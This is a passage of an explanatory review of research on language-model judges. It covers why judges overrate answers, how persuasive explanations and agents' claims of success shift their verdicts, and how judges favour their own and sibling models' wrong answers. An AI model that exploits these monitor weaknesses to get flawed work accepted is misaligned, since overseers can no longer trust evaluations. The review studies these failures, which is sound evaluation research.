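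Unlike the simulated judge, a real judge sees the answer before giving its verdict and can change its mind. Shared mistakes alone are also unlikely to explain the largest gaps. In the experiment with very hard exam questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 89% of the wrong answers with the plain prompt. If it had only compared answers with its own solutions, it would have had to make the same mistake as the answer model in 89% of those cases. Models on HELM agree less often than that, even with only three wrong options to choose from. The exam questions had no options, and four-fifths of the answers came from other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore almost certainly accepted many answers that it would not have given.

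### Judges that repeat each other's errors

Real judges also make the same errors as one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two kinds of judge that grade work against a list of criteria: decision models and ordinary language models. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning. The study tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

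The researchers took the 84 verdicts on which Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, and checked how the three language models had judged the same items. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's error. The expected rate was about 50%, based on how often these judges gave the same wrong verdict on other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider's most confident errors, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated almost as many errors.

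These shared errors did not make the judges lenient. On six of the seven sets of work that supplied the 84 items, Jev and all three language models gave lower grades on average than the human raters. Shared errors can therefore raise or lower a score. Some may not be clear errors, because the human raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 items that had more than one rater. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several causes, including rating conventions missing from the written criteria and similar training, but their data cannot distinguish between them.

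When judges share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. A standard formula converts a panel of *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

equivalent number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

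### Errors inside coherent answers

Judges are much worse at catching the errors of strong answer models than the errors of weak ones. Zhou and colleagues measured this with 15 models, using each as both answer model and judge. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The test used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge problems and 901 problems that required reasoning in ordinary language, all drawn from 12 benchmarks.

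Every model attempted each problem 64 times. The researchers drew eight of these attempts for each model on each problem, half of them correct where possible. Each judge then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict without seeing the answer key.

Weak models fail on easy problems that strong models always solve, so comparing all their wrong answers would be unfair. The team therefore compared wrong answers only on problems that every model had failed at least once, using one wrong answer per model for each problem.

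In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Such a drop can keep the gap between predicted and actual accuracy from shrinking even when the answer model makes far fewer errors. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. The answer model's strength had much less effect on how judges graded correct answers, which most judges accepted more than 70% of the time.

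Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern with a math problem. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick an odd prime (25 of the 36 combinations) or both pick 2 (one combination), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly, noting that the sum is odd if only one person picks 2. But it then included that case in the total and concluded that the sum is always even. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, pointed out the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the answer.

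GPT-4o made a different mistake on the same problem. Early in its solution, it wrote that the sum is even only if both numbers are odd, which leaves out the case where both people pick 2. Every later step followed correctly from that statement, leading to an answer of 25/36. This time, Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false statement in its review, checked the arithmetic and accepted the answer.

The judge solved this problem when grading Llama-3.1-8B's answer, so its error with GPT-4o's answer was not simply a gap in its knowledge. The contradiction in Llama's answer seems to have prompted the judge to do the calculation, while nothing in GPT-4o's answer did. But this is a single example, which the researchers chose to illustrate their explanation.

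### How common are surface errors?

To check the explanation on a larger scale, the team used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong answers for errors that a reader could spot without solving the problem. These were statements that contradict each other, basic mistakes in arithmetic or well-known facts, and answers that never reach a final result. The stronger the answer model, the fewer of its wrong answers contained such errors.

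This fits the idea that judges catch strong models' errors less often because those errors are less visible. However, the result is a correlation across 15 models, and strong and weak models differ in many other ways. A more direct test would compare wrong answers from the same model, with and without surface errors. An AI model also assigned the labels, and it may overlook errors in well-written answers, which would make strong models look more coherent than they are.

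Shared mistakes could produce some of the same pattern. Accurate models have more errors in common, so a strong judge is more likely to repeat a strong answer model's mistake than a weak answer model's. The prime-number case shows that a judge can miss an error it would not have made itself, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Wrong answer keys may also exaggerate the effect. If a problem's key is wrong, nearly every model will appear to fail on it, so the rule for choosing problems tends to keep it in the comparison. Strong models are more likely to have given the truly correct answer, and a judge that accepts it will look too lenient. Still, wrong keys would have to be very common among these problems to explain a drop in the rejection rate from 68% to 17%.

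### Why hard problems mainly hurt correct answers

Zhou and colleagues found that a problem's difficulty mainly affects whether judges accept correct answers. They measured difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a problem, and split the problems into four equal groups. Judges accepted a steadily larger share of correct answers from the hardest group to the easiest, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend.

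Solve-and-match can explain the difference. Suppose a judge solves 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones, and accepts only answers that match its own. It then accepts 90% of correct answers to easy problems but only 30% of those to hard ones. It accepts a wrong answer only when it has made an error that led to the same answer, and there are many ways to be wrong. If two wrong answers match 10% of the time, the judge accepts 1% of wrong answers to easy problems and 7% of those to hard ones. Going from easy to hard problems therefore lowers its acceptance of correct answers by 60 points but raises its acceptance of wrong answers by only six.

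The researchers looked for these mistakes in GPT-4o's written reasoning as a judge. They sampled 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the judge had worked out its own solution and got it wrong. On hard problems, this check found such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrong rejections. Faulty solutions are therefore a major cause, but most wrong rejections must have had another cause or a mistake that the check missed.

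Further evidence comes from questions with three possible answers. A judge that always picks a wrong option never agrees with a correct answer. When the answer model is also wrong, the two pick the same wrong option about half the time, so the judge correctly rejects only the other half. Its balanced accuracy is then about 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random. Judges did fall below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems, some of which had three options, but not in mathematics, where answers were open-ended.

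These results are compatible with the large gaps on very hard exams, because the gap also depends on how many answers are wrong. On a hard test, the extra wrong answers can easily widen the gap more than the judge's greater strictness with correct answers narrows it.

Two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict accepted more correct answers when problems were easier, as the others did, but they also rejected more wrong answers. For such judges, a harder test can also raise the false acceptance rate.

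### Plausible explanations

The clearest experimental evidence is about the explanations that accompany answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge proposed answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. The models saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, but no answer key. The researchers kept the answer the same and changed only the accompanying text, so any change in the verdict had to come from the text or from random variation.

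In the main test, 84 of the 180 answers were correct, an actual accuracy of 47%. Answers came with no explanation, an ordinary justification, the step-by-step reasoning that had produced them, or an argument written to persuade. The table gives averages over the 14 judges, with the gaps calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Text with the answer | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Predicted accuracy | Gap (points) |
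|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 58% | 67% | +20 |
| Ordinary justification | 87% | 70% | 78% | +32 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88% | 71% | 79% | +33 |
| Persuasive argument | 87% | 70% | 78% | +32 |

An ordinary justification increased the gap by about 12 points. The researchers also tried 41 techniques of deliberate persuasion, including threats, but these had no larger effect. The explanations mainly lowered the judges' threshold for accepting any answer, correct or wrong. A measure of discrimination from signal detection theory showed no clear average change in how well judges told correct answers from wrong ones.

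Explanations changed even confident verdicts. When a plausible explanation was added, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers that they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. Generic text with no information about the question reversed only 10% of such verdicts, and some of those reversals may be random variation.

Two control conditions show that judges rewarded added text only when it supported the answer in question, rather than simply rewarding longer answers. On average, the generic text made judges slightly stricter. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter.

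The effect also occurred on 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time on average. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when no explanation was given, but only 77% when the answers came with a persuasive argument. Shared mistakes can't explain this drop, because the answers were the same in both conditions.

Not every judge became more lenient. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, though GPT-5.6 Luna did become more lenient in a separate test of identifying objects in pictures. The effect was also much larger for open models than for commercial ones, which the average doesn't show. The rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points for the open models and by 4 to 13 points for most of the commercial ones.

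The effect may be stronger in normal use. Answer models usually give their reasoning and result as one response, and when Cai and colleagues presented them this way, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by more than in the main test. All these tests used images, which a text explanation can contradict or distract from. But *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) found a similar problem with factual questions and mathematics. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning, and reasoning that seemed high-quality misled strong judges too. In controlled tests, both the fluency and the factual accuracy of the reasoning affected the verdicts.

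### Style and claims of success

It is less clear how much judges respond to writing style itself. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed judges two solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the verdicts from the words in the solutions or from grammatical patterns, such as the order of nouns and verbs. These models could not check the mathematics, but they predicted about 70% to 75% of the verdicts correctly.

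The researchers take this as a sign that judges rely partly on style, but there are other explanations. A predictor that always chose the most common verdict would be right fairly often. Words also reveal a problem's topic and difficulty. And if strong models have a recognizable style, the predictor can use it to guess which solution is correct, and therefore what the verdict will be, even if the judge ignored style.

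In the same study, when exactly one solution was correct and it came from the weaker model, judges often identified it less than 20% of the time. They did much better when the stronger model was right. Stephan and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger models write more convincingly. The same result would also occur if stronger models' errors were harder to spot, or were ones the judge would have made too.

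*RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested the effect of style more directly, using solutions written by students. The researchers took 72 solutions that an AI judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format while keeping the reasoning. The judge still misgraded 64 of them by that much, so style was not the main cause of these errors. The researchers attribute them to the way students reason. Style could still contribute to over-optimism, because the test covered large grading errors in general, not only wrong solutions that the judge had accepted.

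An AI agent's report that it has finished a task can also mislead a judge. Judges of computer-use agents relied more on such reports than on the screenshots, but Sun and colleagues also found that removing the agent's text lowered the judges' accuracy by 7.2 points on average. The text records what the agent did, which a few screenshots can't replace, so a judge that ignored it to avoid false claims would also lose useful evidence.

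## Do judges overrate their own answers and those of sibling models?

Most judges are easier on their own answers than on comparable answers from other models, and many are also easier on sibling models. The UQ experiment hinted at both, since Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers most and OpenAI's judges overrated answers from other OpenAI models. But such results can mix three separate tendencies:

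- General leniency: the judge accepts too many wrong answers, whoever wrote them.
- Self-bias: the judge accepts its own answers more readily than equally good answers from other models.
- Sibling bias: the judge accepts answers from its own model family more readily than equally good answers from other families.

### Why a judge's score for itself proves little

A strong model's answers are more often correct, so even an unbiased judge should give them a higher score. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. If its own answers are right 80% of the time and a rival's 40%, it accepts 78% of its own answers and 54% of the rival's. The 24-point difference comes entirely from the difference in accuracy, though it could be mistaken for self-bias. Comparing over-optimism gaps would wrongly suggest that the judge is biased against itself,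 because its score is 2 points too low for its own answers and 14 points too high for the rival's.

A fair test must hold answer quality constant. Researchers can compare how often a judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts those of other models, or have several judges grade the same answer.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family answer 620 medical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. How highly a model ranks its own answers doesn't by itself separate self-bias from answer quality. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. Qwen3.8-27B put its own answer above only 18.8% of the others, and its answers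 were the weakest.

The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. By this measure, all eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.2 positions out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.9 positions, while Claude Opus 5's was about 1.0 and Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.3.

A judge can favour itself in a ranking without inflating its own score. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. It may mark all answers strictly, but its own less strictly than the rest.

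### Self, same-family and cross-family judging

The broadest comparison with known answers comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They tested 37 open models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics, general and specialist knowledge, and three kinds of generated puzzle (Sudoku, matrix multiplication and a logic problem called 3SAT). The study treats base models, which have only learned to continue text, as separate families from their post-trained versions, which have been trained to follow instructions.

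All 37 models answered the questions, but the main results on judging come from the 21 post-trained models, which belong to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each judge saw a question and an answer without the answer key, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers averaged the results separately for models judging themselves, other models in their family and models from other families.

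Models that answered more questions correctly also tended to give more accurate verdicts. But the better answerers had higher false acceptance rates when judging their own answers or those of sibling models, and slightly lower rates when judging answers from other model families.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards solutions that resemble the judge's own. A skilled model makes few mistakes, but it is likely to repeat them when it checks its work, and its siblings are likely to make the same ones. Its skill helps more in catching mistakes it would not make itself, which are more common in models from other families.

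Some of the contrast would appear even if judges had no self-bias. When a model judges itself, a stronger judge is also a stronger answer model, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' errors are harder to spot. The same is partly true within families, because a strong model's siblings are often strong too. In cross-family judging, all judges grade a broadly similar mix of answer models, so a judge's greater skill can show up as better error detection.

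The family labels probably have the opposite effect, making cross-family judging look more like same-family judging than it should. The study counts the four DeepSeek models as a separate family from Qwen, but they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model.

### Verifier gain

To measure how useful a judge is for choosing answers, Lu and colleagues define

verifier gain = precision − actual accuracy of the answer model

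This is the improvement a model would get from retrying each question until the judge accepts an answer, if it had unlimited attempts and the accepted answers were as reliable as in a single round of judging.

If a model is right half the time, and a judge from another family accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the judge accepts 45 correct and 15 wrong answers out of 100. Precision is then 75%, a gain of 25 points over the model's 50% accuracy. If the model judges itself and accepts the same 90% of its correct answers but 60% of its wrong ones, it accepts 45 correct and 30 wrong. Precision falls to 60% and the gain to 10 points. Predicted accuracy, the share of all answers accepted, rises from 60% to 75%, so the over-optimism gap grows from 10 points to 25.

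The researchers tested this measure on 144 pairs of answer model and judge, drawn from 12 models. Each answer model retried until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times. The gain from a single round of judging predicted the real improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

Gains were largest when the judge and the answering model came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when models judged themselves. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Part of the explanation is arithmetic, since the gain can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, even from a perfect judge.

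Gains were also larger for Sudoku, 3SAT and school mathematics than for questions about facts. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid without solving the puzzle, but it usually has to know a fact already to check it.

### Similar answers and reasoning training

If judges favour solutions like their own, false acceptance should rise with the similarity between the judge's solutions and those of the model it judges. Lu and colleagues tested this with 12 of the models. They converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the two models' solutions to the same problems were.

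More similar pairs had higher false acceptance rates, both in the 24 same-family pairings and in the 108 cross-family ones. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose, but gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. False acceptance also rose with a second measure of similarity, based on how predictable the other model's text was to the judge. Similarity may partly reflect the models' strength, though, because two accurate models will often write similar correct solutions.

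The study also compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which included training to reason. Their accuracy at answering rose by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When the models judged their own answers, they wrongly rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more wrong ones, and their gain from judging fell. Their gain from judging other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

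One explanation is that models trained to reason already check their work while answering, so the mistakes that remain are ones they have already missed once. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This can't be the whole explanation, because post-training also made Qwen2.5 more likely to accept its own wrong answers, even though it rarely checks itself this way.

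### Six models judging the same wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images, separates self-bias from general leniency more cleanly. Six open models answered questions about images from five datasets. The researchers kept only the 20,394 wrong answers, so every time a judge accepted one, it made an error. All six models then judged every answer without being shown which model wrote it, giving 122,364 judgments.

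Comparing raw acceptance rates would still be unfair, because some judges accept more of everything and some models write more convincing wrong answers. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model of the form

log-odds of acceptance = judge + answer model + dataset + self-effect

with further terms for the individual question, the individual answer and the combination of question and judge. The judge term absorbs general leniency, and the answer-model term absorbs how convincing a model's errors are to everyone. The self-effect is what remains when a judge grades its own error.

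The results are odds ratios. Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. The last column of the table converts each ratio into the probability that a judge accepts its own wrong answer, assuming it would have a 50% chance of accepting a comparable one from another model.

| Judge | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% confidence interval | Chance of acceptance, up from 50% |
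|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 | 90% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 | 84% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 | 76% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 | 70% |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 | 70% |

In the study, all six judges were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The study treats related models, such as Google's Gemma-4 and MedGemma, as unrelated, so it does not measure whether judges also favor sibling models.

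Jin and colleagues ran a smaller test, with 600 correct and 600 wrong answers, to see whether the judges favoured all their own answers. On average, the judges accepted their own correct answers about 10 points more often than other models' correct answers, and their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers. The bias seems stronger for wrong answers, but Gemma-4 accounts for most of the difference between the two figures.

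For a model that is right 40% of the time, these two biases would add about 15 points to its predicted accuracy when it judges itself. But general leniency was the bigger problem. In the main test, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Without an 18-point self-bias, they would still have accepted about 53%.

Much of the self-bias may come from models repeating their own mistakes. When the models retried questions they had answered wrong, without seeing their first answers, 79% of the new answers were the same as the original error or compatible with it. This is different from a bias toward a model's own style, but it affects the score in the same way.

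### Each judge's bias towards each model

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) estimated how five models rate themselves and one another. They used MT-Bench, which has 80 general conversations scored from 1 to 10, and MindEval, which has 50 simulated mental-health conversations scored from 1 to 5. For each pair of judge and model, the bias is the judge's average score for that model minus the average from all five judges. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its own MindEval conversations an average of 4.84, while the five-judge average was 4.43, a bias of +0.41.

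A judge that overrates its own answers might overrate every model's answers. The table therefore compares each judge's bias towards itself with its average bias towards the other four models, calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | MT-Bench: itself | MT-Bench: others | MindEval: itself | MindEval: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.89 | −0.55 | +0.78 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.85 | +0.51 | +0.89 | +0.59 |
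| GPT-5.2 | −0.05 | −0.82 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.13 | +0.69 | +0.06 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.09 | −0.51 | +0.41 | −0.59 |

In all ten comparisons, the judge graded its own answers more leniently than those of the other models. GPT-5.2 graded its own answers slightly more harshly than the panel did, but it was even harsher on the other models' answers.

Zhu and colleagues interpret these results as pronounced self-preference, but Qwen's figures have another explanation. On MT-Bench, Qwen gave all five models nearly the same score, between 7.87 and 8.02. A judge that hardly distinguishes between models will overrate the weakest one, which here was Qwen itself. Llama overrated Qwen by even more, 1.26 points. The scores Claude gave on MindEval are stronger evidence of self-preference, because it scored itself higher than the panel did and all four other models lower.

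The judges rate quality, and the standard is the panel's average rating. If all five judges were too generous, the bias estimates would not show it.

### Sibling models

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured sibling bias using a larger and a smaller model from each of four families. No model judged its own answers, so that self-bias would not affect the results. In each of 9,312 judgments, the judge chose the better of two answers.

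The researchers measured each judge's bias by comparing the support its own family's answers received from it with the support they received from the other three judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so both had a bias of 7.6 points. Across all four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. A simpler measure, how much more often a judge favours its own family than other families, gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but it almost exactly tracked the strength of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

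The medical ranking experiment suggests that sibling bias can be almost as large as self-bias. Ansari and colleagues report that judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, and note that this figure mixes self-bias with sibling bias. Combining it with the 1.22 positions for self-bias alone gives a rough estimate of each, assuming that both judges and both answers in each family count equally. Compared with judges from other families, a judge ranked its own answers about 1.4 positions higher and its sibling's about 1.2 positions higher.

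Other studies found smaller or mixed effects:

- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own.
- In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.
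- In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that can read images, the bias was positive in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family preference for any of three model families.

Judges may favor their own answers because they recognize their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models better at recognizing their own text had a stronger self-bias. But Ansari and colleagues found that showing judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, so hiding names is not much of a safeguard.

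Judges may favor answers from their own model family more because the text is familiar than because they recognize who wrote it. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token, as text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though the researchers caution that this does not prove familiarity causes the bias.

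### Is some of the preference earned?

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where an answer key or a program could determine which answer was correct. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

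Models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often, but they also picked the correct answer more often. On MATH-500, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. For the strongest models, the figure was between 81% and 89% on the other two benchmarks.

This shows that strong models are usually right when they prefer their own answers, but not that they judge fairly. If a model had the correct answer in 95 of 100 such comparisons, it would be right 95% of the time just by always choosing itself. The cases where its own answer is wrong are a better test, and strong models did badly on them. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that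 stronger models were wrong less often than weaker ones, but when they were wrong, they tended to prefer their own answers more often.

A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may not be showing self-bias. It probably finds questions it answered wrongly hard to judge, so it might prefer any model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's failed answer with another model's failed answer to the same question, while keeping the better alternative the same. If a judge prefers its own wrong answer 50% of the time and another model's wrong answer 45% of the time, only the five-point difference can be self-bias.

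Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-bias exceeded this baseline, and only about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. The remaining bias varied between models. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B preferred its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65%, 23 percentage points above the baseline. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so with an average probability of 36%, almost exactly what the baseline predicted.

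So correct answers explain much of why strong models prefer themselves, and general difficulty with hard questions explains most of the rest. But neither explains the medical-image results, where every answer was wrong and the analysis adjusted for each judge's leniency. The self-bias there may be larger because the judges saw one answer at a time. In the experiments by Roytburg and colleagues, the judge always saw a better answer as well, which can lead it to reject its own mistake. Judges also produce a predicted accuracy by grading one answer at a time, so the medical-image study is closer to the situation in which over-optimism arises, although its models were small.

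The medical ranking experiment is weaker evidence against the claim that judges prefer their own answers because those answers are better. The judges all ranked the same answers, but there was no answer key and the physicians' review was unfinished, so a judge that ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did may sometimes have been right.

Self-bias is also too small to account for the largest gaps. In the UQ experiment, only 100 of the 500 answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged were its own. Even if all 100 had been wrong and it had accepted every one, it would still have accepted 85% of the other models' wrong answers when given the plain prompt.

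## Does the gap shrink as judges become more capable?

In the UQ experiment, Nie and colleagues report that moving from OpenAI's o3-mini to the stronger o3 as the judge "reduces but does not eliminate this bias". With the plain prompt, the gap fell from 75 points to 36. A gap can shrink because the judge got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or only because it became stricter and lowered its scores by rejecting more answers of every kind.

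### Separating discrimination from strictness

The measure of discrimination used so far, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, can't fully separate the two. A judge that accepts nearly everything has both rates close to 100%, so their difference is small however well the judge could tell the answers apart. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") avoids this problem. It comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise.

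Suppose the judge gives every answer a hidden plausibility score. The scores of wrong answers form a bell curve, and the scores of correct answers form a second bell curve of the same width, centred somewhat higher. The judge accepts every answer that scores above a threshold. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is d′. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the judge does no better than chance. If d′ is 3 or more, the curves hardly overlap.

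Nobody can see the hidden scores, but the two acceptance rates are enough to work out d′. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

Moving the threshold changes both acceptance rates but not d′. The table shows four judges, each with a d′ of 1, grading a model that is right 13% of the time, as in the UQ experiment.

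| Strictness | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Gap (points) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 98% | 84% | +73 | 15% |
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | +41 | 20% |
| Strict | 50% | 16% | +7 | 32% |
| Very strict | 16% | 2% | −9 | 51% |

All four judges tell correct answers from wrong ones equally well, yet their gaps range from +73 to −9 points. Strictness raises precision, but the strictest judge rejects 84% of the correct answers.

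The position of the threshold has its own measure, the criterion c. Cai and colleagues calculate both for their judges of image questions. In terms of the acceptance rates,

c = −½ × (z(true acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate))

A judge with a c of 0 has its threshold halfway between the two curves. A negative c means the judge is lenient, and a positive c means it is strict.

In practice, discrimination and threshold can change together. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on 168,000 trials of telling true from false facts. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, altered discrimination as well as the threshold.

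### From o3-mini to o3

The acceptance rates reconstructed earlier from the published precision and accuracy give these values for the plain prompt:

| | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate | 97% | 78% |
| False acceptance rate | 87% | 45% |
| d′ | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Criterion c | −1.50 | −0.33 |
| Gap (points) | +75 | +36 |

From o3-mini to o3, discrimination rose only slightly, while the threshold became much stricter. Changing one at a time shows how much each contributed to the smaller gap. If o3-mini had kept its threshold but had o3's discrimination, its gap would have fallen from 75 points to about 74. If it had kept its discrimination but had o3's threshold, the gap would have fallen to about 39. The stricter threshold therefore accounts for at least 36 of the 39 points by which the gap shrank.

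The simpler measure, the difference between the two acceptance rates, suggests a larger improvement, rising from 10 points for o3-mini to 34 for o3. But o3's threshold could account for most of that gain, since o3-mini would have reached about 28 points by adopting it. The larger difference is still useful in practice to anyone comparing answer models.

The exact values of d′ are uncertain, because only about 65 of the 500 answers were correct and o3-mini rejected just two of those. Its d′ would have been 0.56 if it had rejected one more, and 1.04, higher than o3's, if it had rejected one fewer. The margin of error on the difference between the two judges is roughly 0.7, so o3 may have been considerably better than o3-mini at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, or somewhat worse. But the change in threshold is much too large to be due to chance. The calculation also assumes two bell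 curves of equal width, which nobody has checked for these judges.

The results with the detailed prompt support the same reading. The gap fell from 71 points for o3-mini to about 16 for o3, but d′ also fell, from about 1.25 to 0.63. The drop in d′ may be due to chance, since o3-mini rejected only one correct answer. Still, o3 was much stricter than o3-mini under both prompts, but seemed better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers under only one.

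A stricter threshold alone could have closed the gap, even if o3-mini were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. At a high enough threshold, it would have accepted about 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its predicted accuracy would then have matched the actual accuracy of 13%, but seven in ten of the answers it accepted would still have been wrong.

### Does judging skill grow faster than answering skill?

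A more hopeful sign, mentioned earlier, is that accuracy rose faster from o3-mini to o3 for verdicts than for answers. Nie and colleagues describe this as a widening gap between judging and answering. If this continued, each new generation of models would be better able to check answers it could not produce.

Because most of the answers were wrong, greater strictness alone would also produce such a rise, and we can estimate its size by separating discrimination from threshold. With the plain prompt, o3-mini's verdicts were right 24% of the time and o3's 58%. If o3-mini had used o3's threshold with no better discrimination, it would have been right about 55% of the time. If it had matched o3's discrimination but kept its own threshold, it would have been right about 26% of the time. The widening gap that the UQ team observed may therefore be mostly a change in strictness. These figures come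 from the 500 answers used to compare prompts, and the team's chart covers more answers, but the share of wrong answers affects both in the same way.

Other research also suggests that the advantage of judging over answering depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier work in which one team found no such advantage for Qwen-2 models on factual questions, and another found cases where models were better at producing answers than at checking them. In the paper's own experiments, models trained on invented facts were reliably better at checking than producing them only during a certain stage of exposure to the facts.

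### When a stronger judge helps

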